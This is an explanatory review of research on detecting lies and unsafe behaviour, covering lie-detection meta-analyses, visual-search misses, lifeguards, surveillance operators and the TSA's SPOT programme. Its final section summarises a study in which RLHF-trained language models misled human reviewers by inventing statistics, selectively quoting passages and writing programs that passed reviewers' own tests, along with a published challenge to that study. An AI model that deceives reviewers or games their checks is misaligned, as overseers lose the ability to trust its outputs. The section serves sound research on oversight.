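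Hartwig and Bond calculated the 0.93 from the other three averages rather than measuring the match in individual studies, and they assumed that the errors of the two formulas were unrelated. If the errors are related as they are in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even at 0.73, perfect weighting would raise accuracy only to about 0.27.

Hartwig and Bond also found that cues were on average almost three times as strongly correlated with judgements of deception as with actual lying. They concluded that observers overestimate how much the cues reveal, but this does not necessarily follow. If someone judged statements only by their number of details, that cue would have a correlation of −1 with their judgements and only −0.20 with lying, even though they were making the best possible use of it.

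### Why a formula can do better than a person

Weak cues may be more useful in combination. *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) pooled data on 26,866 messages from 144 groups of senders. For each group, researchers had used a statistical formula to predict lying from at least two cues. The predictions correlated with actual lying at 0.52 on average, compared with 0.43 for the strongest single cue in each study. Hartwig and Bond estimated that such formulas would classify 67.9% of new statements correctly, compared with the 54% that people average.

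The formula has an easier task than a human observer. Researchers score the cues in many statements made under similar conditions, then choose the weights that best fit the known answers. An observer usually hears a single statement from a stranger and has no answers to learn from. The formula also applies its weights consistently, which people do not.

A formula fitted to known answers also picks up coincidences, a problem called overfitting. With 64 statements, for example, a formula using ten cues unrelated to lying would still typically show a correlation of about 0.4. Hartwig and Bond excluded studies that had selected cues by how well they fit the data. They also applied a standard correction that lowered the average correlation from 0.52 to 0.42, and the 67.9% figure is based on the lower value. Studies that used more cues did not report better predictions, which is mildly reassuring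 because overfitting usually gets worse as cues are added.

But the correction only estimates how the formulas would perform, and Hartwig and Bond did not test them on new statements. Their 2011 analysis used only correlations already adjusted for the number of cues. These averaged 0.36, which converts in the same way to about 65% correct. The conversion also turns observers' accuracy of 0.21 into about 58%, so part of the apparent gap between formulas and people comes from how the percentages are calculated.

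A more serious problem, according to Levine (2018) in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, is that a cue may point to lying in one study and to honesty in the next. Correcting for coincidences cannot solve this. In experiments that Levine and colleagues published in 2005, two people each told four lies and four truths. Three of the four cues recommended by earlier research pointed the wrong way. The two speakers also differed from each other far more than their lies differed from their truths. A formula fitted to one set of speakers could therefore fail badly on another.

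Effects have also tended to shrink as evidence has accumulated. A 1981 meta-analysis estimated the difference in vocal pitch between lies and truths at 2.26 standard deviations, but by 2003 the estimate was 0.21.

What people say seems to be a better guide to whether they are lying than how they behave. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity*, report that the number of details is the best of the commonly studied verbal cues, with a difference of 0.55 standard deviations between truths and lies. If the scores for truths and lies follow equally wide bell curves, the best cut-off would classify about 61% of statements correctly. An interviewer would first need to know where to set the cut-off, which is difficult when some honest people say little and some liars talk at length.

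The 2014 meta-analysis also gives little support to the argument that high-stakes lies are easier to catch. The formulas did about as well with highly motivated senders (0.55), most of whom were lying to cover up a crime, as with unmotivated ones (0.54). Hartwig and Bond suggest that high stakes affect honest people in much the same way as liars. But only 16 groups were highly motivated, so the analysis could have missed a moderate difference.

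### Do people detect lies without knowing it?

Some psychologists think people notice more than their answers reveal. *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016) proposes that signs of lying set off an unconscious threat response. In this account, people become aware of those signs only when the danger of being deceived outweighs the social consequences of calling someone a liar.

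In one experiment, participants watched people lie or tell the truth and later saw the same faces flashed too briefly to notice. After a liar's face, participants were quicker to classify words such as "deception". In another study, people felt less comfortable after talking to a friend whom the researchers had told to lie, although their direct judgements of the friend's honesty were no better than chance.

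Other studies suggest that conscious thought interferes with detecting lies. Participants were right 60% of the time when researchers described the task as unimportant, but only 46% of the time when researchers called lie detection a sign of intelligence and promised a reward for accuracy. Patients whose brain damage impaired their understanding of speech scored 60%, while healthy observers scored 47%. These differences look more impressive than a score of 60% because the weaker group in each comparison did worse than guessing.

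ten Brinke and colleagues agree with critics that the effects in the word experiment were modest, and they cite no studies for most of the specific predictions they list. They also accept that changing the cost of an accusation can change response bias. If frightened observers catch more lies, they may simply be accusing more people. And a small average difference in reaction times does not show that anyone can tell whether a particular statement is a lie.

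The lens model suggests a further limit, because unconscious processes rely on the same weak cues as conscious ones. For this reason, Hartwig and Bond thought that encouraging people to rely on intuition might improve accuracy, but only slightly. People may well react to lies in ways they do not report, but the evidence does not yet show that these reactions could guide a decision about one person.

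### What training changes

If observers already weight the cues fairly well, teaching them about cues should help little. Levine reviews three meta-analyses of training, all of which found some improvement. In the earliest, by Frank and Feeley (2003), trained observers were right 58% of the time, compared with 54% for untrained observers.

The most recent of the three, by Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2014), covered 30 experiments with 3,614 participants. On average, trained observers scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than untrained ones, but the results varied widely with the kind of training.

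| Training | Experiments | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on whether each answer was right | 4 | 0.19 |
| Body language, voice or both | 10 | 0.28 |
| A combination of methods | 9 | 0.34 |
| Verbal content | 7 | 0.65 |

Training had the largest effect when it taught people to look for features of verbal content, such as a logical structure, reported conversation, sensory details and admissions of forgetting. This would be expected if words carry most of the useful information. Training about the voice alone had no measurable effect.

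The small gain from feedback disappeared when the researchers removed one unusually favourable experiment. This is evidence against the idea that police and other professionals fail to improve mainly because they seldom learn whether they were right. The evidence is weak because the participants learned only whether each answer was correct, not which cues they should have used, and they had far less practice than a career provides.

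The average gain may also overstate how much future training would help. Published experiments found nearly twice the effect of unpublished ones (0.37 against 0.20), and most participants were students. Courses of 20 minutes or less had no measurable effect.

### Better discrimination or more suspicion?

Training could raise accuracy on lies by making people say "lie" more often. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy on lies and truths separately, trained observers improved by 0.42 standard deviations on lies and by a negligible 0.06 on truths. Greater suspicion alone would have made them worse at recognising truths, so on average they seem to have become slightly better at telling the two apart, as well as more likely to say "lie".

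Levine reports that, with training, accuracy on lies rose from 49% to 55% and accuracy on truths fell from 58% to 56%. Discrimination (d′) improved slightly, from about 0.18 to 0.28, but remained very poor. Observers also lost most of their truth bias, with c falling from 0.11 to almost zero.

Courses that taught people to recognise truths improved accuracy on truths by 0.78 standard deviations and on lies by 0.25, whereas courses in recognising lies improved accuracy on lies by 0.55 and had no effect on truths. However, only four experiments tested courses in recognising truths, and all four taught verbal cues, so the benefit may have come from those cues rather than from looking for honesty.

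Levine also argues that researchers should compare real training with a placebo, a course that teaches irrelevant cues. In the 2005 experiments, observers trained in cues recommended by earlier research did not improve. Training helped only when the researchers first analysed the test statements and taught the cues that happened to work in those statements. Even then, accuracy was 58% after real training, 56% after the placebo and 50% with no training. Both courses made people much more likely to answer "lie".

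This is strong evidence against courses in body language, since a police officer cannot know which cues will give away a particular suspect. It is weaker evidence against training in general. Across five experiments that Hauch and colleagues pooled, fake training or feedback had no reliable effect, so the placebo gain may have been unusual. And because Levine's experiments tested nonverbal training, they don't show whether lessons on verbal content would do better than a placebo.

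### Asking better questions and using evidence

Another approach is to give the observer better information. *A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) reviews three ways to do this: making the interview more mentally demanding, encouraging people to say more, and asking unexpected questions. For example, an interviewer might ask for a story in reverse order, which should be harder for a liar, who is already working to keep the story consistent. In an experiment by Vrij and colleagues that Hartwig and Bond describe, reverse order made the cues to lying more pronounced, and observers judged these statements more accurately than those told in the normal order.

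Across the studies in the review, these techniques correctly identified 67% of lies and 67% of truths. Overall accuracy was higher, at 71%, presumably because some studies reported only a combined figure. Fourteen studies compared the techniques directly with standard interviews, and the techniques did better.

Accuracy of 67% for both lies and truths gives a d′ of about 0.9, compared with 0.24 for unaided observers. That accuracy is only slightly better than the 65% that British police officers scored with real police interviews, so most accusations would still be wrong where lies are rare. Levine is also sceptical of the theory behind the techniques. He regards it as another theory based on cues and thinks its supporters rely too much on their own experiments.

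Interviewers can also withhold evidence and see whether the suspect's account contradicts it. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2005) tested this with a mock theft in which innocent and guilty participants all touched a briefcase, but only the guilty ones stole a wallet from it. When interviewers revealed at the start that they had found fingerprints on the briefcase, both groups gave plausible explanations, and observers could not tell them apart. When interviewers kept the fingerprints secret and asked whether the person had seen or touched a briefcase, liars often denied having been near it. Their answers contradicted the evidence, so observers did not have to rely on the liars' behaviour.

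The method requires relevant evidence that the suspect does not know about. An innocent person may also contradict the evidence because they forgot something or are afraid, so a contradiction still needs an explanation.

Active questioning can help without such evidence. Levine describes a randomised trial at international airports by Ormerod and Dando (2014), in which security agents screened passengers who were secretly working for the researchers under false identities. Agents trained to question passengers about their accounts caught about two-thirds of them, while agents trained to look for suspicious behaviour caught 3%. These figures do not show how many genuine passengers either group wrongly suspected.

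## How well can people spot unsafe behaviour while watching for it?

In most of the experiments on drunkenness and lying, observers knew whom to judge and when. Lifeguards and camera operators get no such prompt and may watch for hours while nothing happens. They have to notice a dangerous event as well as interpret it correctly, so if they are looking somewhere else, they can miss a danger they would easily have recognised.

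Psychologists have found that people keeping watch get worse at detecting targets as time passes (the vigilance decrement) and miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains why the two effects need separate study. Vigilance experiments use signals that appear briefly and vanish. A lifeguard faces a similar task, and may lose the chance to see a swimmer go under if their attention lapses. Baggage screeners and radiologists examine an image that stays on the screen until they choose to move on, but a screener can still miss a knife that is in full view.

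### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target was present. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In other laboratory studies, untrained searchers missed at least 40% of targets when 10% or fewer of the images contained one. Targets are often much rarer in real screening. In North America, a radiologist can expect three or four cancers in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer.

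Training does not stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, later experiments found this effect in radiologists and in officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports. Drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

Miss rates at work can be even higher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These figures do not isolate the effect of rarity, which would require testing the same people on common targets. The 95% figure is so far above the laboratory results that something besides rarity, such as better-hidden weapons, probably contributed.

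People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that both hits and false alarms fall as targets become rare.

An example shows why searchers might do this. It uses the miss rates from the 2005 experiment and assumes that searchers wrongly flagged 7% of safe bags when half of the bags held a weapon. That gives a d′ of 2.95 and a neutral criterion (c = 0). If discrimination stays the same and misses rise to 30%, c must rise to about 0.95 and false alarms must fall to about 0.8%. The table shows what each criterion would produce among 10,000 bags, of which 100 hold a weapon.

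| Criterion | Weapons missed | Safe bags flagged | Total errors | Flagged bags that hold a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (c = 0) | 7 of 100 | 693 of 9,900 | 700 | 12% |
| Strict (c = 0.95) | 30 of 100 | 75 of 9,900 | 105 | 48% |

The strict screener makes far fewer mistakes overall, so someone who tries only to be right as often as possible will gradually become stricter. This is harmful because missing a weapon matters much more than searching a bag needlessly.

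Eye-tracking research points to another cause. When targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects, and they miss many targets because they never look at them, not because they weigh the evidence and find it too weak. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes the usual explanation, which is that people who seldom find anything learn to stop searching sooner.

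Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to help people find rare targets, and only one worked. Making people search more slowly did not help, which suggests that stopping too early isn't the only reason they miss targets. Having two people search together and adding common targets to keep searchers alert also failed. Detection of rare targets improved after short bursts of searching in which targets were frequent and searchers learned whether they were right. False alarms also increased, so the bursts may have made searchers more willing to report a target without making them better at recognising one.

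Later attempts to reduce the effect have had mixed results. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not raise sensitivity above what hospitals get by having two readers check every scan. Showing searchers where they had already looked did not help either. Motivating people and giving them false feedback did reduce the effect, though an employer could hardly keep misleading its staff this way.

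### Lifeguards and time on watch

Lifeguards have to watch for a rare event, drowning, over long shifts. Sharpe and Smith (2024), in *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour*, asked lifeguards with different amounts of experience to watch for drowning incidents over an extended period and recorded their eye movements. Detection declined gradually in every group.

Experienced lifeguards kept up a higher level of detection for longer than less experienced ones. They also kept looking at as many places, for about as long each time, while the gaze of less experienced lifeguards changed during the task. Experience seems to help people keep searching, but Sharpe and Smith call these findings initial. People who find the work easy may also be more likely to stay in it, so the comparison cannot show that years on the job produced the advantage.

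Experiments of this kind also have to include far more drownings than a lifeguard would see at a real pool, because otherwise there would be too few to measure detection. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so lifeguards may detect drownings less reliably at work than in the laboratory.

*Lifeguards*, an article on drowning prevention, cites an industry document's figure of over 500 deaths a year at American pools with lifeguards. Anecdotal evidence suggests that in most cases the lifeguard did not notice the person in trouble. A miss rate can't be calculated from deaths alone, because they leave out the swimmers whom lifeguards noticed and rescued.

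Lack of time is probably not the main reason for these misses. *The Visible Behaviour of Drowning Persons*, a pilot study of video recordings, concluded that there is ample time to recognise drowning. It also found that drowning looks more varied than earlier descriptions suggested. A lifeguard who has learned to expect one pattern of behaviour may watch attentively and still overlook a drowning swimmer who doesn't fit it.

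### Predicting violence from camera footage

Camera operators have to anticipate what people are about to do, which seems closer to judging a liar's intentions. Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues (2004) tested this in *What happens next?* with 100 real surveillance recordings from British towns and cities. Eighteen scenes led to a fight or vandalism, another 18 looked as similar to these as possible but led to no crime, and the other 64 showed various ordinary situations. Fifty professional observers and 50 people without experience made their predictions on a six-point scale.

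Observers could tell the scenes that led to crime from both ordinary scenes and similar ones. The similar scenes were a much harder test because observers could not rely on obvious differences, such as that between a crowd outside a nightclub and an empty street. Gestures and body position were the most useful signs.

People seem to be better at spotting unsafe behaviour than at detecting lies from how someone acts. This may be because liars try to look honest, while someone working up to a fight often squares up, points and shouts without trying to hide it.

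The professionals, however, did about as well as the novices, and Grant and Williams found the same in 2011. Troscianko and colleagues warned that their professionals were mostly men, so a sex difference might have hidden a benefit of experience. A further experiment left open the possibility that women are better at the task.

The experiment did not test the hardest part of an operator's job, finding the right scene to watch. Gill and Spriggs surveyed 11 control rooms in 2005 and found between 27 and 520 cameras per operator, with up to 175 feeds on display at once. Even an operator who interpreted each scene perfectly while watching it would miss most of what happened on the other screens.

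Crime was also far more common in the experiment, at 18% of scenes, than on a quiet street, where most alarms would be false.

Experience may change how operators gather information. In the University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events*, the psychologist Christina Howard says that operators seem to watch an ambiguous event for longer before they decide. Experienced lifeguards had a similar advantage, as they kept searching when others tired. In lie detection, professionals have little chance to benefit from knowing where to look, because the person they are judging is already in front of them.

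### The American airport behaviour-detection programme

The TSA tried to detect terrorists by watching how airport passengers behaved. Its programme, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), began operating widely in 2007 and had cost about $900 million by 2012. That year, about 3,000 behaviour detection officers worked at 176 airports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined SPOT several times.

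GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) describes how two officers watched the queue at a checkpoint for signs of stress, fear or deception. The TSA estimated they needed less than 30 seconds for an average passenger. Each sign carried points. Passengers with enough points had to go through a pat-down and a bag search, while the officers chatted with them and looked for further signs. If the total passed a higher threshold, or the officers found something such as a forged document, they called the police.

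The Intercept (2015) published the confidential scoring sheet. Fidgeting, whistling and sweaty palms earned one point each, while arrogance, a cold stare and a rigid posture earned two. Appearing to be in disguise earned three. Officers took two points off for a married couple if both were over 55. The signs of deception included a fast blink rate and covering the mouth when speaking.

The TSA said that no single behaviour would lead to a referral. But an anonymous former manager of the officers told The Intercept that virtually every passenger would show several of the listed behaviours. One disgruntled manager's account is weak evidence, but trembling and arriving late are common in airports.

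Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret some of the signs differently. The TSA had not measured how well officers agreed. Across 49 airports, officers made between 0 and 26 referrals per 160 hours of work, and at least 76 of the 2,199 officers were not linked to any referral in two years. The airport where an officer worked accounted for more of the variation in referral rates than anything else GAO measured. The TSA reasonably replied that airports have different passengers and airlines, but it could not supply the data to test whether this explained the variation.

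#### The validation study

In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, published a study meant to test whether SPOT worked. At 43 airports, officers screened 23,265 passengers chosen by SPOT procedures and 71,589 who were supposed to have been chosen at random. DHS counted a passenger as high-risk if officers found forged documents or a serious prohibited item, or if the police made an arrest. It reported that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify such a passenger, depending on the outcome used.

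GAO concluded that the comparison could not support the claim. The same officers chose the passengers and searched them, so they knew which ones had aroused suspicion and may have searched the others less thoroughly. The contractor that ran the study had trained them to treat everyone the same way but could not fully control what they did.

The arrest figures had a more serious flaw. Passengers in the SPOT group, who were chosen for their behaviour, started the search with enough points for a referral, while those chosen at random started with few or none. Officers called the police at the same total for both groups, so passengers in the SPOT group were more likely to reach it. Since only the police could make an arrest, the scoring rules alone would have produced more arrests in that group.

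The reasons for arrest also differed. Everyone arrested after random selection had forged documents or serious prohibited items. Most of those arrested after a SPOT referral had neither, and the police held them for reasons such as outstanding warrants, disorderly conduct or being drunk in public. An officer's ability to notice a drunk passenger is weak evidence that the officer could notice someone planning an attack.

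Some airports did not choose passengers for the random group at random. At one, officers thought of a number, such as seven, and picked the seventh passenger. Officials at several airports left out types of passenger they thought it unreasonable to search. If these passengers were low-risk, as GAO suspected, leaving them out would have made the random group riskier and made SPOT look less effective than it was. The flaws therefore did not all favour the programme, which makes it hard to say how large the true difference was.

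Officers collected 61% of the data on randomly chosen passengers between July and September 2010, compared with 33% of the data on SPOT passengers, so the two groups also differed in the time of year they travelled.

DHS also tested the signs individually, using records of 247,630 referrals, and found that 14 of 41 were more common among high-risk passengers. When GAO repeated the analysis with the full set of records, it found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who were not high-risk.

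There are two reasons to be cautious about the second result. GAO itself judged the records too unreliable for this kind of analysis, partly because the database had room for only eight behaviours per passenger. The records also covered only people who had already scored enough points for a referral. Within such a group, a passenger with one sign needs fewer of the others to reach the threshold, so a useless sign can appear to indicate innocence because it takes the place of a useful one.

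Even if SPOT were 52 times better than random selection, the study's highest estimate, it would be of little practical help against terrorism. If one passenger in ten million were a terrorist, officers would refer about 190,000 people for every terrorist they found.

In the 2011 and 2012 fiscal years, officers at the 49 airports referred about 61,000 passengers for further screening and called the police about 8,700 of them. The police arrested 365, or 0.6% of the passengers referred for screening. TSA officials said they rarely learned whether an investigation had found a link to terrorism.

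Nobody knows how many dangerous passengers the officers missed, so the programme's sensitivity is unknown. It may well have been low, since agents looking for suspicious behaviour in Ormerod and Dando's airport trial had a sensitivity of 3%.

#### The agency's reply

DHS rejected the recommendation to limit funding. It argued in a letter to GAO that the auditors had introduced errors by using different statistical methods. It added that an independent panel had agreed that SPOT was substantially better than random selection. GAO answered that it had first reproduced the study's results with the original methods, and that the panel had not seen the data or the full report.

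A stronger objection from DHS was that most experiments on lying used trivial lies in laboratories, whereas SPOT looked for fear and stress in people who might be about to carry out a suicide attack. GAO pointed out that some of the studies it had reviewed involved serious lies. But the objection had some merit, because a study of lying does not test whether officers can recognise a frightened attacker.

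An officer may correctly see that a passenger is frightened but still not know whether the cause is a bomb, a fear of flying or being watched by the officer. DHS quoted a 2008 National Research Council report that found good support for a link between behaviour and simple emotions, weaker support for deception, and none for highly complex mental states. An intention to attack an aircraft is presumably one of these complex states.

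DHS also complained that GAO had ignored research on what people say, although officers spent much of their time talking to passengers. According to GAO, under SPOT procedures officers held these conversations after the referral, so the conversations could not explain how officers chose whom to search. They might still have helped officers decide when to call the police.

A small study of a similar programme in another country suggests that officers may respond to appearance. Passengers whom officers chose for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than passengers chosen at random, but no more likely than people with similar physical attributes. The researchers concluded that profiling explained the difference from the random group better than behaviour did.

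#### What happened afterwards

Congress withheld $25 million from the TSA in 2015 until the agency reported on its evidence. According to GAO, the TSA ended the separate programme in the 2017 fiscal year and moved its officers to ordinary screening work. The agency also cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and gave GAO 178 sources to support them.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) accepted only three of these sources as valid evidence, and together they supported eight of the 36 signs. Of the rest, 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Some of the others were sound research on a different question.

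The remaining 28 signs may still be useful, despite the lack of valid evidence for them. But the TSA had been using such signs for a decade, and a later GAO report found that the agency had data on the effectiveness of its baggage screening and explosives-detection dogs but none on that of behaviour detection.

### Unrecorded dangers and hindsight

DHS could not observe terrorist intentions, so it scored its officers against forged documents and arrests. Unsafe behaviour is often similarly hard to score because most of it does no harm. If a builder climbs an unsecured ladder and comes down safely, there is no accident report to reveal that the site supervisor failed to notice. If the supervisor stops the builder, nobody can prove that an accident would have followed. A driving examiner who passes a dangerous candidate is unlikely to hear about the candidate's later near misses.

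Accident records give a distorted picture of how well observers spot unsafe behaviour. They include the unsafe acts that led to accidents but leave out nearly all the others, so nobody can calculate sensitivity or specificity from them.

The camera study had a milder form of this problem because it defined positive cases by what happened next. If a friend pulled two angry men apart in one of the similar scenes, the study would have counted a prediction of a fight as wrong, even though the danger may have been real.

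Researchers can avoid relying on outcomes by asking experts which situations are hazardous. Smith, Obine and colleagues (2025) did this in *An Investigation of the 10:20 Protection Rule for Detecting Aquatic Hazards*, a study of how lifeguards should scan a pool. They made two 30-minute videos with scripted and unscripted hazards, and water-safety experts reviewed the footage until they agreed on what counted as a hazard. This method includes dangers that hurt nobody, but the score depends on the experts' opinion, so a lifeguard who notices a hazard the experts missed will be marked wrong.

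Another difficulty is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how an event ended to think it was more predictable than it was. An investigator who watches a recording of a drowning knows which swimmer to look at and that the splashing was not play. The signs seem obvious, and the lifeguard who missed them seems careless, although the lifeguard was watching every swimmer without knowing that any of them would drown.

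Hindsight can also make observers seem better than they are. In 2008 the JASON Program Office reviewed behaviour-detection programmes for the Department of Defense and criticised claims of success based on after-the-fact explanations. If a nervous passenger turns out to be carrying drugs, officers may conclude that guilt made the passenger nervous. They have no reason to reconsider an equally nervous passenger who was carrying nothing. JASON also objected to counting the discovery of drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as evidence that officers could identify terrorists.

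In a fairer test, observers judge a mix of cases that ended badly and similar ones that did not, without knowing which is which. The camera study met this standard, but an accident inquiry usually starts with a single case in which investigators already know someone was harmed.

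## Can reviewers tell when an AI model's answer is wrong?

Errors by AI models can be easier to verify than unsafe acts, because most unsafe acts leave no record. Researchers can run an AI-written program through a full set of tests, or check an answer about a story against the story, and then see whether a reviewer judged it correctly.

The reviewer is looking for errors, so a wrong answer is the positive case. Accepting a wrong answer is a false approval (a miss), and rejecting a correct one is a false rejection (a false alarm). A false rejection mostly wastes time, but a false approval puts a wrong answer into use and can also influence how the model behaves in future.

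### How a reviewer's mistake can become a training signal

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to rate a sample of outputs and use the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate any output. They then adjust the original model over many rounds so that the reward model gives its outputs higher scores.

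Developers want correct outputs, but the ratings record only which outputs people believed were correct. If raters tend to approve wrong answers that quote statistics, the reward model will probably give those answers high scores, and training will make them more common. In theory, RLHF could therefore make a model's errors harder to notice without making them rarer.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether human reviewers could tell when an AI model's answer was wrong. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 and became prominent evidence on the subject, although other researchers have since challenged its method.

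### Wrong answers before and after RLHF

The experiment had two tasks. In the first, a version of Llama-2-7B answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing between two possible answers and writing an argument for its choice. In the second, a version of DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems. Both are small and much weaker than the models people now review.

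For the question task, the researchers ran RLHF twice with different reward models. One learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from preferences on ChatbotArena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated reviewers in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

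Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the arguments. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code on their own tests. The researchers had dropped candidates who did badly in training, and they paid more for correct judgements. Reviewers did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

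| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | Wrong answers approved, after RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Questions, ChatbotArena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% and 45.7% |

The paper's headline figures for the rise in wrong answers approved, 24% on questions and 18% on programs, are percentage points. In relative terms, reviewers approved wrong answers about 60% more often in both cases. The share of wrong answers they caught fell from 59% to 35% on questions and from 70% to 52% on programs.

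RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but reviewers' approval rate for their outputs rose by 6.0 points in the first row, 9.4 in the second and 14.3 in the third.

Wen and colleagues do not report false rejections separately, but these figures allow an estimate of how they changed. An extra false approval raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while an extra false rejection raises the error rate and lowers the approval rate. If the share of correct outputs stayed constant, subtracting the rise in the approval rate from the rise in the error rate and halving the result gives the change in false rejections. As a share of all outputs, false rejections rose by about five percentage points in the first row, fell by one in the second and did not change in the third. False approvals therefore made up about two-thirds of the additional mistakes in the first row and nearly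 all of those on programs.

The reviewers who checked answers to questions did poorly even on answers from the model before RLHF, where guessing would have made them wrong half the time. The time limit probably explains much of this. Most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the reviewers could only search the passage for relevant parts. The people who established the correct answers had no time limit. The results therefore apply to hurried checking, which may be realistic for collecting ratings but not for a careful audit.

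Between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after RLHF, so the researchers ruled out a few gullible reviewers as the cause. They also ruled out reduced effort, because reviewers spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and tested them a little more.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for correct answers instead of answers that pleased a simulated reviewer. These models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled reviewers far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than the training method itself, caused most of the problem.

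### What made the wrong answers convincing

On the question task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the inventions were more plausible after RLHF. In one example, the RLHF-trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the reviewer cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The model also quoted real phrases from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so a reviewer who checked the quotation would find it there.

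The model's arguments also became more consistent after RLHF. Before, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which reviewers noticed easily. Afterwards, it usually defended the same answer throughout, and its faulty steps were harder to spot. Training left the errors in place but removed many of the contradictions that had helped reviewers find them.

When judging programs, reviewers relied mainly on tests they wrote themselves. Incorrect programs from the model before RLHF typically failed a reviewer's first test, but incorrect programs from the model after RLHF could pass all three to five tests the reviewer wrote. In one case, the RLHF-trained model's program passed every test the reviewer tried but only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

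The trained model's incorrect programs were also more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so reviewers found the logic harder to follow and relied even more on testing. The programs contained fewer of the obvious errors that reviewers looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Reviewers' stated confidence was somewhat useful for spotting wrongly approved programs, but of little use for wrongly approved answers to questions. After the model was trained with RLHF, reviewers more often approved wrong arguments with 100% confidence, whereas they usually approved wrong programs with 75%. Wen and colleagues suggest that reviewers knew the programming problems were hard and hesitated to call any program bug-free. But the payment scheme discouraged people from answering "unsure", so their stated confidence is not a reliable probability.

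### The challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that serious bugs in the training code may account for a large part of these results. They had planned to build on the experiment but became suspicious when their own copy of the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. The pre-RLHF model that the original team released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

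They traced this to the training code, which cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the remaining text insufficient to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases, so the model being trained could usually only guess.

The reward model had even less information, because it was given the question, the two answers and the argument but none of the passage. It could not check whether a quotation was genuine or an answer correct, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. Chandna and colleagues consider both problems major bugs that a commercial developer would try to avoid, and point out that the paper mentions neither. Both would encourage a model to be persuasive, so they probably made the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary RLHF.

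The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code that reviewers found hard to read. Chandna's team would still be surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

#### What they reran

The team reran only the question task with the ChatbotArena reward. Using roughly the original set-up, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward model's scores rose during training while the share of correct answers fell slightly. They then made three changes:

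- they gave the full story to both the model and the reward model;
- they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts;
- they changed the prompts, so that the model gave its reasoning before its answer.

With all three changes, RLHF raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment the share had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

The team also ran a version with the new model and prompts but the original cuts to the story, so that the model in training saw only a shortened story and the reward model saw none of it. Accuracy barely rose above guessing, which shows how much the full story mattered. But the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return, which is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for that pattern. The change of model or prompts must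 have mattered too. The result still weakens the original finding, since it suggests that the effect depends on details of one set-up.

Chandna and colleagues failed to reproduce the conditions that were supposed to produce misleading answers, but they did not repeat the human study, so they did not test whether the repaired model would mislead reviewers. That model was still wrong in 28% of cases, and reviewers might find those errors more convincing than the errors it made before training. The team also did not rerun the programming task, or the question task with the other reward.

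#### What remains in dispute

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team says the flaws in the reward models were an intrinsic part of the design, because real raters also work with limited information. The team adds that common training software truncates long texts, that many companies cannot afford to train on full texts, and that nobody prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

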